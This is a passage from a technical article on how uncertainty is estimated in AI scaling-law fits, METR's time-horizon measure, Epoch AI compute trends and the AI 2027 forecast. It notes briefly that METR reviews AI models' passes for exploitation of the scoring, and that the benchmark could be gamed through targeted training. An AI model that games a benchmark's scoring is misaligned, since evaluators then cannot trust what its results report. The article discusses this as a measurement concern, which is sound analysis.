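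Neither version can detect that the formula is wrong, because every refit uses the same formula. If the trend changes beyond the largest run, no resample contains evidence of it. Both versions also miss errors that all the runs share, as happened in Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's setup. Cagnetta and colleagues found a milder case on a set of children's stories. Their bootstrap error for one exponent was 0.003, but the 95% intervals from different model families together ranged from 0.31 to 0.34.

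### Resampling related runs together

The basic bootstrap treats every run as independent. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained one language model at each size, then fine-tuned it five times on each task with different random seeds. Chance variation in a model's original training affects all five fine-tuned copies, so they are weaker evidence about that size than five separately trained models would be.

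A bootstrap that draws from all the fine-tuned copies at once understates the uncertainty when copies of the same model share some of their variance. With eight sizes and five copies of each, a resample of 40 has only a 0.5% chance of missing any particular size, so the refitted lines hardly vary. Ivgi and colleagues instead drew eight sizes with replacement and then five copies within each size drawn. This left a given size out of 34% of the resamples, and the intervals were considerably wider. As a rough guide, if half of the variance is common to all five copies of a model, the true standard error of an average is about 1.7 times what the first method gives.

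Ivgi and colleagues also compared two model shapes. One shape did better at small sizes, but the intervals for the two overlapped at larger sizes, so it was unclear from the fits which would be better there.

Other studies resample groups that match their designs. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), on language models that reuse their layers, resamples 24 combinations of compute budget and architecture instead of 116 separate runs. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) resamples six dataset sizes and three seeds, because the delta method, a common approximation, understates the uncertainty in small samples. But six sizes are few for a curve with three constants. About a quarter of such resamples contain three or fewer distinct sizes. With three, the curve can pass almost exactly through the average losses, and with fewer, it is not determined.

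Grouping cannot measure variation that the experiment did not produce. Ivgi and colleagues had one original training run per size, so they could not separate the effect of the seed from the effect of size. If every run in a ladder uses the same recipe, the whole ladder is a single group.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction bases the width of the interval on past forecasting errors. In the split version, the analyst fits the curve to some runs and sets others aside for calibration. With nine calibration runs, the largest error gives a 90% interval. If that error is 2%, the interval extends 2% on either side of the new forecast.

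This works because the new run's error is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so it exceeds the other nine only one time in ten. The runs have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the errors do not have to be normal and the curve does not have to be right. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration runs, and with fewer the only guaranteed interval is infinitely wide. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for fitted formulas, lists wide intervals in small samples as a practical drawback of the approach. It also warns that the narrower intervals based on normal errors can be too optimistic.

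Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (2026), apply the split method to the logarithm of the loss. They simulated data resembling that from the Pythia models and tested intervals at compute levels beyond the calibration range. The usual 95% least-squares intervals had joint coverage of 61.3%. The conformal intervals had a target of 90% and reached 89.7%. Joint coverage normally requires every held-out result to fall inside its interval, which is harder than covering one result at a time, so the choice of measure may explain part of the least-squares shortfall.

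Extrapolation violates the exchangeability assumption. A run with 300 times the compute is not interchangeable with the runs in the ladder, and its error will probably be larger than theirs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that conformal intervals do not control errors outside the range of the calibration data. They also guarantee coverage only on average, not at any particular scale. With a single threshold for the logarithmic errors, the interval has the same percentage width at ten times the compute as at a thousand times. The simulation is evidence that the method can work when errors beyond the range resemble those within it, but in real training runs they may not.

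An analyst could restore much of the guarantee by calibrating on comparable forecasts that extrapolate about as far. For a forecast at 300 times the fitted compute, the analyst would need at least nine such forecasts, and few developers have that many.

### A Bayesian forecast trained on simulated curves

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible curves, and gives more weight to the curves that fit the data better. The uncertainty in its forecast then includes the differences between these curves as well as noise.

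In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) defined the prior by simulating 1.6 million curves. Some fall smoothly, some fall with up to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. They trained a neural network to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. Given real measurements, the network produces a probability distribution for the result at any larger scale in a single pass, without searching for constants.

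Lee and colleagues scored each method by the average log-likelihood of the held-out results, which is higher when the method assigns those results more probability. On image tasks, their network scored 3.33 and the best conventional Bayesian fit scored 3.02. On language tasks, the scores were 2.77 and 2.53. On curves that fall, rise and fall again, the network scored 2.57 and the best alternative scored 1.32. On a large collection of language-model curves, it practically tied with an earlier network built for learning curves.

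The network's stated probabilities were less reliable than these scores suggest. Lee and colleagues also measured the squared gap between the stated probability of an interval and how often the result fell inside it. Their network averaged between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the dataset, and most of the alternatives did worse. The square roots of those averages give typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points, although curves with few held-out points would show sizeable gaps even with a perfect method.

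The prior limits how good the forecast can be. Lee and colleagues set up the training so that a curve falling at the last observed point never had a new break later, because they had found that allowing for unexpected breaks made the forecasts too uncertain and less accurate. The intervals therefore leave out the change of regime that a long extrapolation is most likely to encounter. In one test, the network was given only the first falling stretch of a curve and failed to predict the later rise. Lee and colleagues consider such cases inherently unpredictable.

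### Reading a published interval and testing its coverage

Intervals with the same label can account for different sources of error. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) computes its 95% intervals by resampling the large-compute results used for testing 10,000 times, while keeping the fitted curves fixed. These intervals show how much the average error depends on which results were in the test. The paper states that they exclude uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the curves, so they don't give a range for the next model's accuracy.

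Bryant and Liu instead refit each formula to 200 resamples of the training runs and test it on the same held-out runs each time. On their smallest dataset, with 35 runs, their formula's typical error was 1.4%, with a 95% range of 0.5% to 9.1%. That range shows how much the error varies with the choice of small runs used for fitting, but the test set has only four runs, and they warn against reading anything into narrow margins there.

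A reader therefore needs to know whether an interval describes the curve or a new run, what the analyst resampled, and whether the floor and formula stayed fixed. Repeated runs help the reader judge the noise. In one dataset that Bryant and Liu used, runs with the same settings typically differed by 0.027 in loss, but in three cases they differed by 0.17 to 0.36. A prediction interval for a single new run on such data should not be much narrower than these differences.

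The most direct test of an interval is to repeat the forecast on past runs. The analyst hides all runs above some compute level, fits the rest, calculates the interval at the scale of a hidden run and checks whether that run's result falls inside it. Runs at the same compute should be hidden or fitted together, as they are in Bryant and Liu's tests, because leaving one of a pair in the fit would make the forecast too easy. The extrapolation factor should match that of the planned forecast, because success at twice the fitted compute is weak evidence that the interval would hold at 300 times.

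A small number of tests can establish only so much. If 95% intervals are correct, three or more misses in ten independent tests would happen only about 1% of the time, so that many misses would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Ten successes out of ten are less informative, since intervals with a true coverage of 74% would still pass all ten tests about one time in 20. Marin's accurate forecast is a single test. Repeated tests on one ladder also share a recipe and most of their small runs, so ten cutoffs on one ladder provide much less evidence than ten separately trained ladders. The analyst should report the width of the intervals along with their coverage, because a wide enough interval will pass any such test.

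## How METR's time horizon is estimated

Each point on METR's time-horizon chart comes from its own curve fit. METR gives an AI model tasks of very different lengths, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. As with a scaling law, the result depends on the data, the formula, the fitting criterion and how the error bars are calculated.

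### Tasks, people and attempts

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The suite now has 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, and five AI research problems from RE-Bench. No task takes a person more than about 30 hours.

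A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Across the suite, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher, according to Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the measure's main authors. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure. The professionals start without any background on the task, so someone who already knew the code would be faster.

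The AI model attempts each task six to eight times. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers then look for passes the model got by exploiting the scoring.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR describes the probability of success on a task of length t with a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

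Tasks from one family resemble each other, so METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon h of about 12 hours and a slope β of about 0.6. These values give an 80% horizon of 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 11 minutes, which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

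A steeper slope brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original suite at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 0.87 in the formula above. With that slope, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would mean an 80% horizon of almost two and a half hours. Both horizons are calculated from the same fitted curve. Kwa notes that an AI model's 80% horizon can therefore fall because the model got better at very hard tasks, since those successes flatten the curve.

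METR calculates error bars with a grouped bootstrap that draws task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. The grouping matters because repeated attempts at the same task add little information. Drew Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, an AI model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time, compared with 83% in METR's data.

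The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the resulting interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

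Until 3 March 2026, METR's code mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the likelihood it maximised. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme. Here it pulled every slope β towards zero, the value at which task length has no effect on success.

A small change in slope can shift the 50% horizon by hours. Suppose the data fix an AI model's success rate on three-hour tasks at 70%, as in the example with a 12-hour horizon. If the slope drops by a tenth, from 0.6 to 0.54, a curve through the same point reaches 50% at 14 hours instead of 12, and the 80% horizon falls by about seven minutes.

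Alexander Barry of METR reported later that month that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had instead made weak models' 50% horizons too low, because most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon and the flattened curve crossed 50% at too short a task length. The 80% horizons had generally been too low for both strong and weak models.

Barry then examined METR's other choices and found several that flatten the curve in much the same way. He mostly used Opus 4.6 as the example because it was the model closest to the edge of the suite.

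### Failures on easy tasks

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models sometimes fail them. The likelihood criterion penalizes such failures heavily. One failure where the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success adds as much to the penalty as ten failures where it predicted 50%. A flatter curve reduces this penalty by predicting a lower chance of success on short tasks, but its predictions for long tasks are then less accurate.

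To see how much this mattered, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

He then tried about a dozen alternatives. Some limit how much failures on easy tasks affect the fit, for example by capping the predicted success rate at 99.5% or by minimising squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood. Others replace the logistic with a curve that has thicker tails, or with a moving average that assumes no formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable alternatives varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other AI models were generally less sensitive to the choice of method.

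Barry compared the fits by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, both by squared error and by likelihood. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. The shared slope is steeper than the one fitted to Opus 4.6 alone, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

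Nguyen and Fithian confirmed in October that the shared slope predicts better, on 11 of 12 measures. They then improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length, along a curve common to all AI models. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Using the curve mostly affects AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of whose new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. It gives less reason to doubt the figures for recent models.

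### Public tasks and noisy human times

About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. An AI developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not, so Barry repeated the fits with only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of its problems, which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had never solved. On another, about scaling laws, the success rate rose from 25% to 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation problems. Barry thought the gains were genuine, but a handful of tasks had still moved the headline figure by almost five hours.

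The task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four human attempts would narrow the first range to a factor of about 1.6, but a single expert estimate cannot be narrowed this way. The longest recorded lengths are also more likely to be too long than too short, because an overestimate can move a task to the top of the list.

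Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also tried SIMEX, which adds more noise to the data, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. On the fitted trend, doubling the noise in the data would raise Opus 4.6's horizon by about 56%, and removing the noise would lower it by 36%. This correction is uncertain because it is an extrapolation and because the simulations varied widely, with the added noise raising the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

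The choices also interact. These are estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, in hours:

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's method) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

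For the last three curves, the figures without noise removal are calculated from the percentage changes that METR published. The curves nearly agree once the noise is removed. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from how errors in the human times affect each one, though the choice of tasks still matters.

Every figure in the table lies inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Barry correctly concluded that reasonable choices generally stay within METR's intervals. But all the alternatives are below 12 hours, and the lowest are close to the bottom of the interval. In March 2026, 12 hours was therefore probably too high a best guess, even though the interval around it was wide enough.

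Counting failed human attempts would instead raise the horizons. METR counts only successful ones, although a person who gives up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Kwa defends leaving out the failures by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In November the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the intervals by only 14%. An error shared by all the human times would matter more, because every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR hired were systematically slow or fast by as much as individuals typically differ. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all these variations.

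### Too few tasks where they count

During 2025, the best AI models had time horizons of roughly one to four hours. METR's original suite had 14 tasks in that range, according to an outside critic's count.

His main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR published the first chart. It succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Only six tasks fell in that range, and most were cybersecurity contests, which test a skill that developers may have held back for safety reasons.

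Six tasks are too few to distinguish bad luck from a real weakness. With a 59-minute horizon and the average slope, the curve predicts a success rate of about 27% on a three-hour task. If results were independent across tasks, an AI model with that success rate would fail all six about one time in seven.

The critic also worried that the measure could be gamed. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and a developer could train a model on similar tasks to get a longer horizon. Because so few tasks decide the result, succeeding at one or two more would change it. METR's comparison of public and private tasks doesn't rule this out, because a developer can practise a type of task without seeing the task itself.

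In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the people whose completion times METR used were a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that the tasks were contrived. METR had made the second criticism itself when it listed ways its tasks differ from real work.

Kwa conceded much of this in January 2026. He wrote that the small number of tasks had been fine at first but was becoming a problem as AI models improved, and that most of the longer tasks had no human completion times. METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It meant the interval to be taken seriously, and Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He defended the long-run trend by arguing that it spans such a large range of task lengths that an error of this size in any one point hardly changes it.

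METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models on the larger suite that followed that month, which gave a direct test of how much task selection matters. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new values were within the old intervals. But the change of tasks affected GPT-5's horizon more than almost any of the curve changes Barry later tried affected Opus 4.6's, which fits his view that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty.

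### The estimates in December 2026

By May 2026 this suite was also too easy for the best models. METR added its warning about figures above 16 hours on the day it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the chart.

Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week means 40 hours, that is longer than any task in the suite Barry analysed.

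His percentages describe one AI model near the limit of one set of tasks, so they don't carry over to the newest estimates. On a suite with longer tasks, Opus 4.6 should no longer be near the limit, and its horizon should be easier to estimate precisely. Estimates for models that come close to the new limit will be sensitive in the same way. The regularisation correction still matters to anyone using older charts, because figures published before 3 March 2026 can be up to about a quarter too high for the models that were newest at the time.

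Errors in the human completion times have probably become a bigger problem. Paying several people to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. If the new estimates are as noisy as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Independent errors partly cancel over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would not. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of task length. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length would make a jump in the horizon overstate progress, while a stretch where it rises steeply would make the horizon understate progress.

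Some of the new tasks also test judgement, which a single horizon based on software work does not capture. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Horizons can also differ between kinds of work. Kwa reported in January that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

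## Extending trends by calendar date

Forecasters estimate the doubling time of METR's time horizons by fitting a straight line against release date, and Epoch AI fits similar lines to computing power. Fitting a straight line doesn't require a search that could stop too early, but the forecast still depends on which points the analyst includes and how long the trend continues.

### From a slope to a doubling time

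Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the quantity and t the release date in years. Least squares fits y = a + b·t, where the slope b is the number of doublings a year. If the quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12·ln 2 / ln g.

Growth of 2.5 times a year means doubling about every 9 months, and growth of 5 times a year means doubling every 5.2 months.

An error in a trend line's slope matters more for a distant forecast than an error in its level. Suppose an analyst estimates that a target is ten doublings away and that each doubling takes four months. If today's value is actually half the estimate, the target will be reached four months later than forecast. If each doubling actually takes five months, it will be reached ten months later, and this delay grows with the number of doublings.

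Individual points can have large errors. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes came nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, and those two points alone give a doubling time of 3.9 months. The doubling time would be 2 months at the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 and 10 months at the lower end. Using more models averages out some of this error, but all the horizons come from the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. METR uses the bootstrap to include this uncertainty in the trend.

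### Training compute and the definition of the frontier

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fits the logarithm of training compute to release date for models released up to May 2024. Its growth rates vary widely with the choice of models and period:

| Models and period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable models since February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
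| Frontier models since 2010, current definition | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier models since 2010, older definition | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0 |
| Frontier models after a bend in 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Frontier models after a bend in 2018, with them | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models, after a bend in mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

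Notable models are those that are highly cited, historically important, widely used or the best on a recognised benchmark. Under the current definition, a frontier model was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The older definition took models well above the average for a two-year window. The growth-rate intervals for the two definitions do not overlap, because each interval measures only the scatter of the models chosen. Changing the cutoff from the top ten to any number from five to twenty makes little difference, giving growth rates between 5.15 and 5.44.

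To test whether the trend had changed, Epoch AI also compared a straight line with a line that bends and one that bends and jumps. It scored each using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises poor fit and extra constants, so lower is better. For frontier models, the straight line scored 239, the bend 201, and the bend with a jump 195. A line with a break beat the straight line in all 1,000 bootstrap samples.

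Two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, strongly affect this result. Most of their compute went into simulating games, and they came out just before the apparent break, so they raise the growth rate before it and lower the rate after it. Without them, the bend still scores clearly better than the straight line, but adding the jump no longer improves the score. The slowdown therefore appears with or without the two systems, but its size depends on them.

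Epoch AI then checked its rates against later models. Starting from GPT-3, which used 3×10^23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4 to 5 times a year predicts 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month and used an estimated 2×10^25 FLOP. This is a weak test because the data used to estimate the rates included GPT-4. When the data included only models released before GPT-3 or at about the same time, the estimated growth was 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. The notable-model rate predicts about 8×10^24 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 2.6, and the frontier-model rate predicts about 6×10^25 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of about 3.

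Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The estimate is based on the five largest models. Five more years of growth would multiply compute by about 1,000 at the low end of that interval and 7,800 at the high end.

### AI chip capacity before and after 2023

Epoch AI also estimates the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It infers the numbers from company revenues, chip prices and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* fits a line to the logarithm of these quarterly estimates from 2022 to late 2025. The growth rate is 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every 7 months (6 to 8).

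On 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. This was down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand. The newer rate is outside the earlier interval, but both can be correct for their own periods.

The quarterly figures behind the earlier estimate show the reason. Nvidia's sales, measured in H100-equivalents, rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. Combined sales by Nvidia and Google rose from about 91,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. A single line fitted from 2022 onwards averages a nearly flat year, a year of roughly sixfold growth and a period of slower growth, so its slope matches the growth rate in none of them. Epoch AI calculated the interval from the standard error of the slope,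 which assumes a constant growth rate. Over three years, quarterly sales would grow by a factor of about 16 at 2.5 times a year and about 36 at 3.3 times a year.

Changes in coverage also affect the earlier slope. The data include sales by Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI expects the omission to have little effect, because these companies made up less than 10% of the total at that point. That figure holds for cumulative sales, but the regression uses quarterly sales, and the three companies made up about 25% of sales in that quarter. If their share had been the same in 2022 and 2023, filling in the missing sales would lower the growth rate from 3.3 to about 3.0. Their earlier share was probably smaller, so this is close to an upper limit on the error. A fit that starts in 2024 avoids the problem.

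The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in each quarter's sales. For the third quarter of 2023, estimated sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips range from 219,000 to 307,000. Overestimating every quarter by the same percentage would not change the slope, but a percentage error that grew over time would.

Juniewicz and You saw some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024. The slowdown was not statistically significant, and they suggest it may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, studied a different measure, the record computing capacity at a single site. Using a regression on only ten observations, he found that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

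### Four shapes for the time-horizon trend

In early 2026, a statistician outside METR fitted METR's data with a Bayesian model that estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend together. Estimating them together carries the uncertainty in each horizon into the trend. METR's standard method does this separately, with the bootstrap. The statistician tried four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, roughly every four months in METR's own regression on these data.

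All four curves fitted about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores, the summed log probability the model gives each result when that result is hidden, differed by at most about 6 points. Their Brier scores, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, were all about 0.067. But the curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the others eventually passed any threshold.

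The statistician calculated dates for a horizon of 125 years at an 80% success rate, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project had linked to the automation of coding. With the quadratic and the power law weighted equally, the average date was June 2030 for tasks of typical difficulty for their length and April 2031 for a randomly chosen task of that length. With the straight line, both dates were about 1.7 years later. The two definitions of 80% success give current horizons that differ by roughly a factor of ten, but the dates differ by less than a year because the choice of definition changes the level of the trend without changing its slope.

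Kwa replied that METR's record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier models badly. Kwa expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best. The statistician refitted all four shapes to the longer record, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points. The longer record had a bend among the early models that no single smooth curve fit well, but the statistician did not try a line with a break because each fit took so long to run.

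The similar scores are weak evidence that the four trends are equally good. The model lets each AI system's ability depart from the trend, so whatever the trend's shape, the model can predict a hidden attempt from the same system's other attempts. Hiding all of the newest systems' results would be a harder test and closer to a forecaster's task.

### The curve in AI 2027

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic prepared the forecast behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of their two methods extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches a threshold, which Jurkovic set at 1.5 months and Lifland at ten years. They gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon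 takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

S = T + qT + q²T + … = T + qS, so S = T/(1 − q).

With their central values, T is 4.5 months and q is 0.9, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The first n doublings take T(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q). Solving this for n gives the horizon at time t:

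H(t) = H₀·(1 − (1 − q)t/T)^(ln 2/ln q).

From the forecast's starting horizon of 15 minutes, the curve compares with regular doublings as follows:

| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 working years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 working years | 161 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

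The two curves are hard to tell apart in the first year. On the accelerating curve, the choice of threshold for a superhuman coder hardly affects the date. That curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's after 37, although Lifland's is 80 times longer. With regular doublings, the two dates would be 28 months apart. The value of q matters far more. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 30 months if q is 0.85 and after 90 months if q is 0.95.

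### titotal's objections and the replies

The pseudonymous physicist titotal derived this formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and objected that the forecast gave no uncertainty for the 10% reduction or for the starting horizon. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the central curve above, those 36 extra doublings delay Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months.

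The forecast also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so even the curve labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially. When titotal applied this assumption to past years, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. With the speed-up included, the central accelerating curve did not match METR's past data.

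titotal fitted METR's 11 points with the accelerating curve and with another three-constant curve. Both followed the points closely, but by 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months, so a better fit to those data would not have settled which curve to use. A graph that the AI 2027 team presented as its projection also turned out not to come from the model. It used a 15% reduction instead of 10%, and it left out the two earliest models, which made the curve appear to fit better.

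Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model and acknowledged other mistakes. In a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Lifland conceded that the choice of accelerating curve was "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's alternative less plausible. Lifland mainly argued that long tasks need few new skills, so going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Even without this effect, Lifland put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. The revised model added uncertainty about the reduction and generally moved the forecasts a year or two later.

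Mowshowitz agreed that the forecast had understated its uncertainty, but added that progress could be faster as well as slower. Mowshowitz thought the nanosecond test exposed a flaw, but one that mattered little for a forecast starting at 15 minutes. Mowshowitz also argued that the curve described a future effect and did not have to match the past, and that titotal was judging a forecast by the standards of physics. That is a fair defence of using judgement, but if past data cannot test the acceleration, the forecast date depends mostly on the forecasters' choice of q, and the simulation adds little evidence for that date.

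The AI Futures Project also became more critical of the method later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls forecasting from the time horizon serviceable but says it has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. When one reader removed the acceleration from a later version of the project's model, the forecast arrival of the automated coder was not until 2042.

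### Forecasts against later results

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, two years of the scenario's progress would take about three years.

In January 2026, a forecaster who has since joined METR predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, five times the record at the time. By early March this already looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had by then reached 12 hours, though that was probably too high.

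If the week-long tasks that the newest models could reportedly finish by autumn mean a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that came about 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. Four doubling schedules give these horizons after 19 months:

| Schedule | Horizon after 19 months |
|---|---|
| Every 6.5 months, close to METR's long-run trend | 7 hours |
| Every 4.5 months | 18 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 36 hours |
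| Every 3.5 months | 42 hours |

The long-run trend was much too slow over this period. The accelerating schedule comes close, but so does a constant doubling time of 3.5 months, which METR had measured for 2024 and 2025 before AI 2027 came out. The comparison is also rough, because a twofold error in the estimated lengths of METR's newest tasks would be enough to make the 4.5-month schedule look right.

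## What has to be disclosed for a fit to be checked

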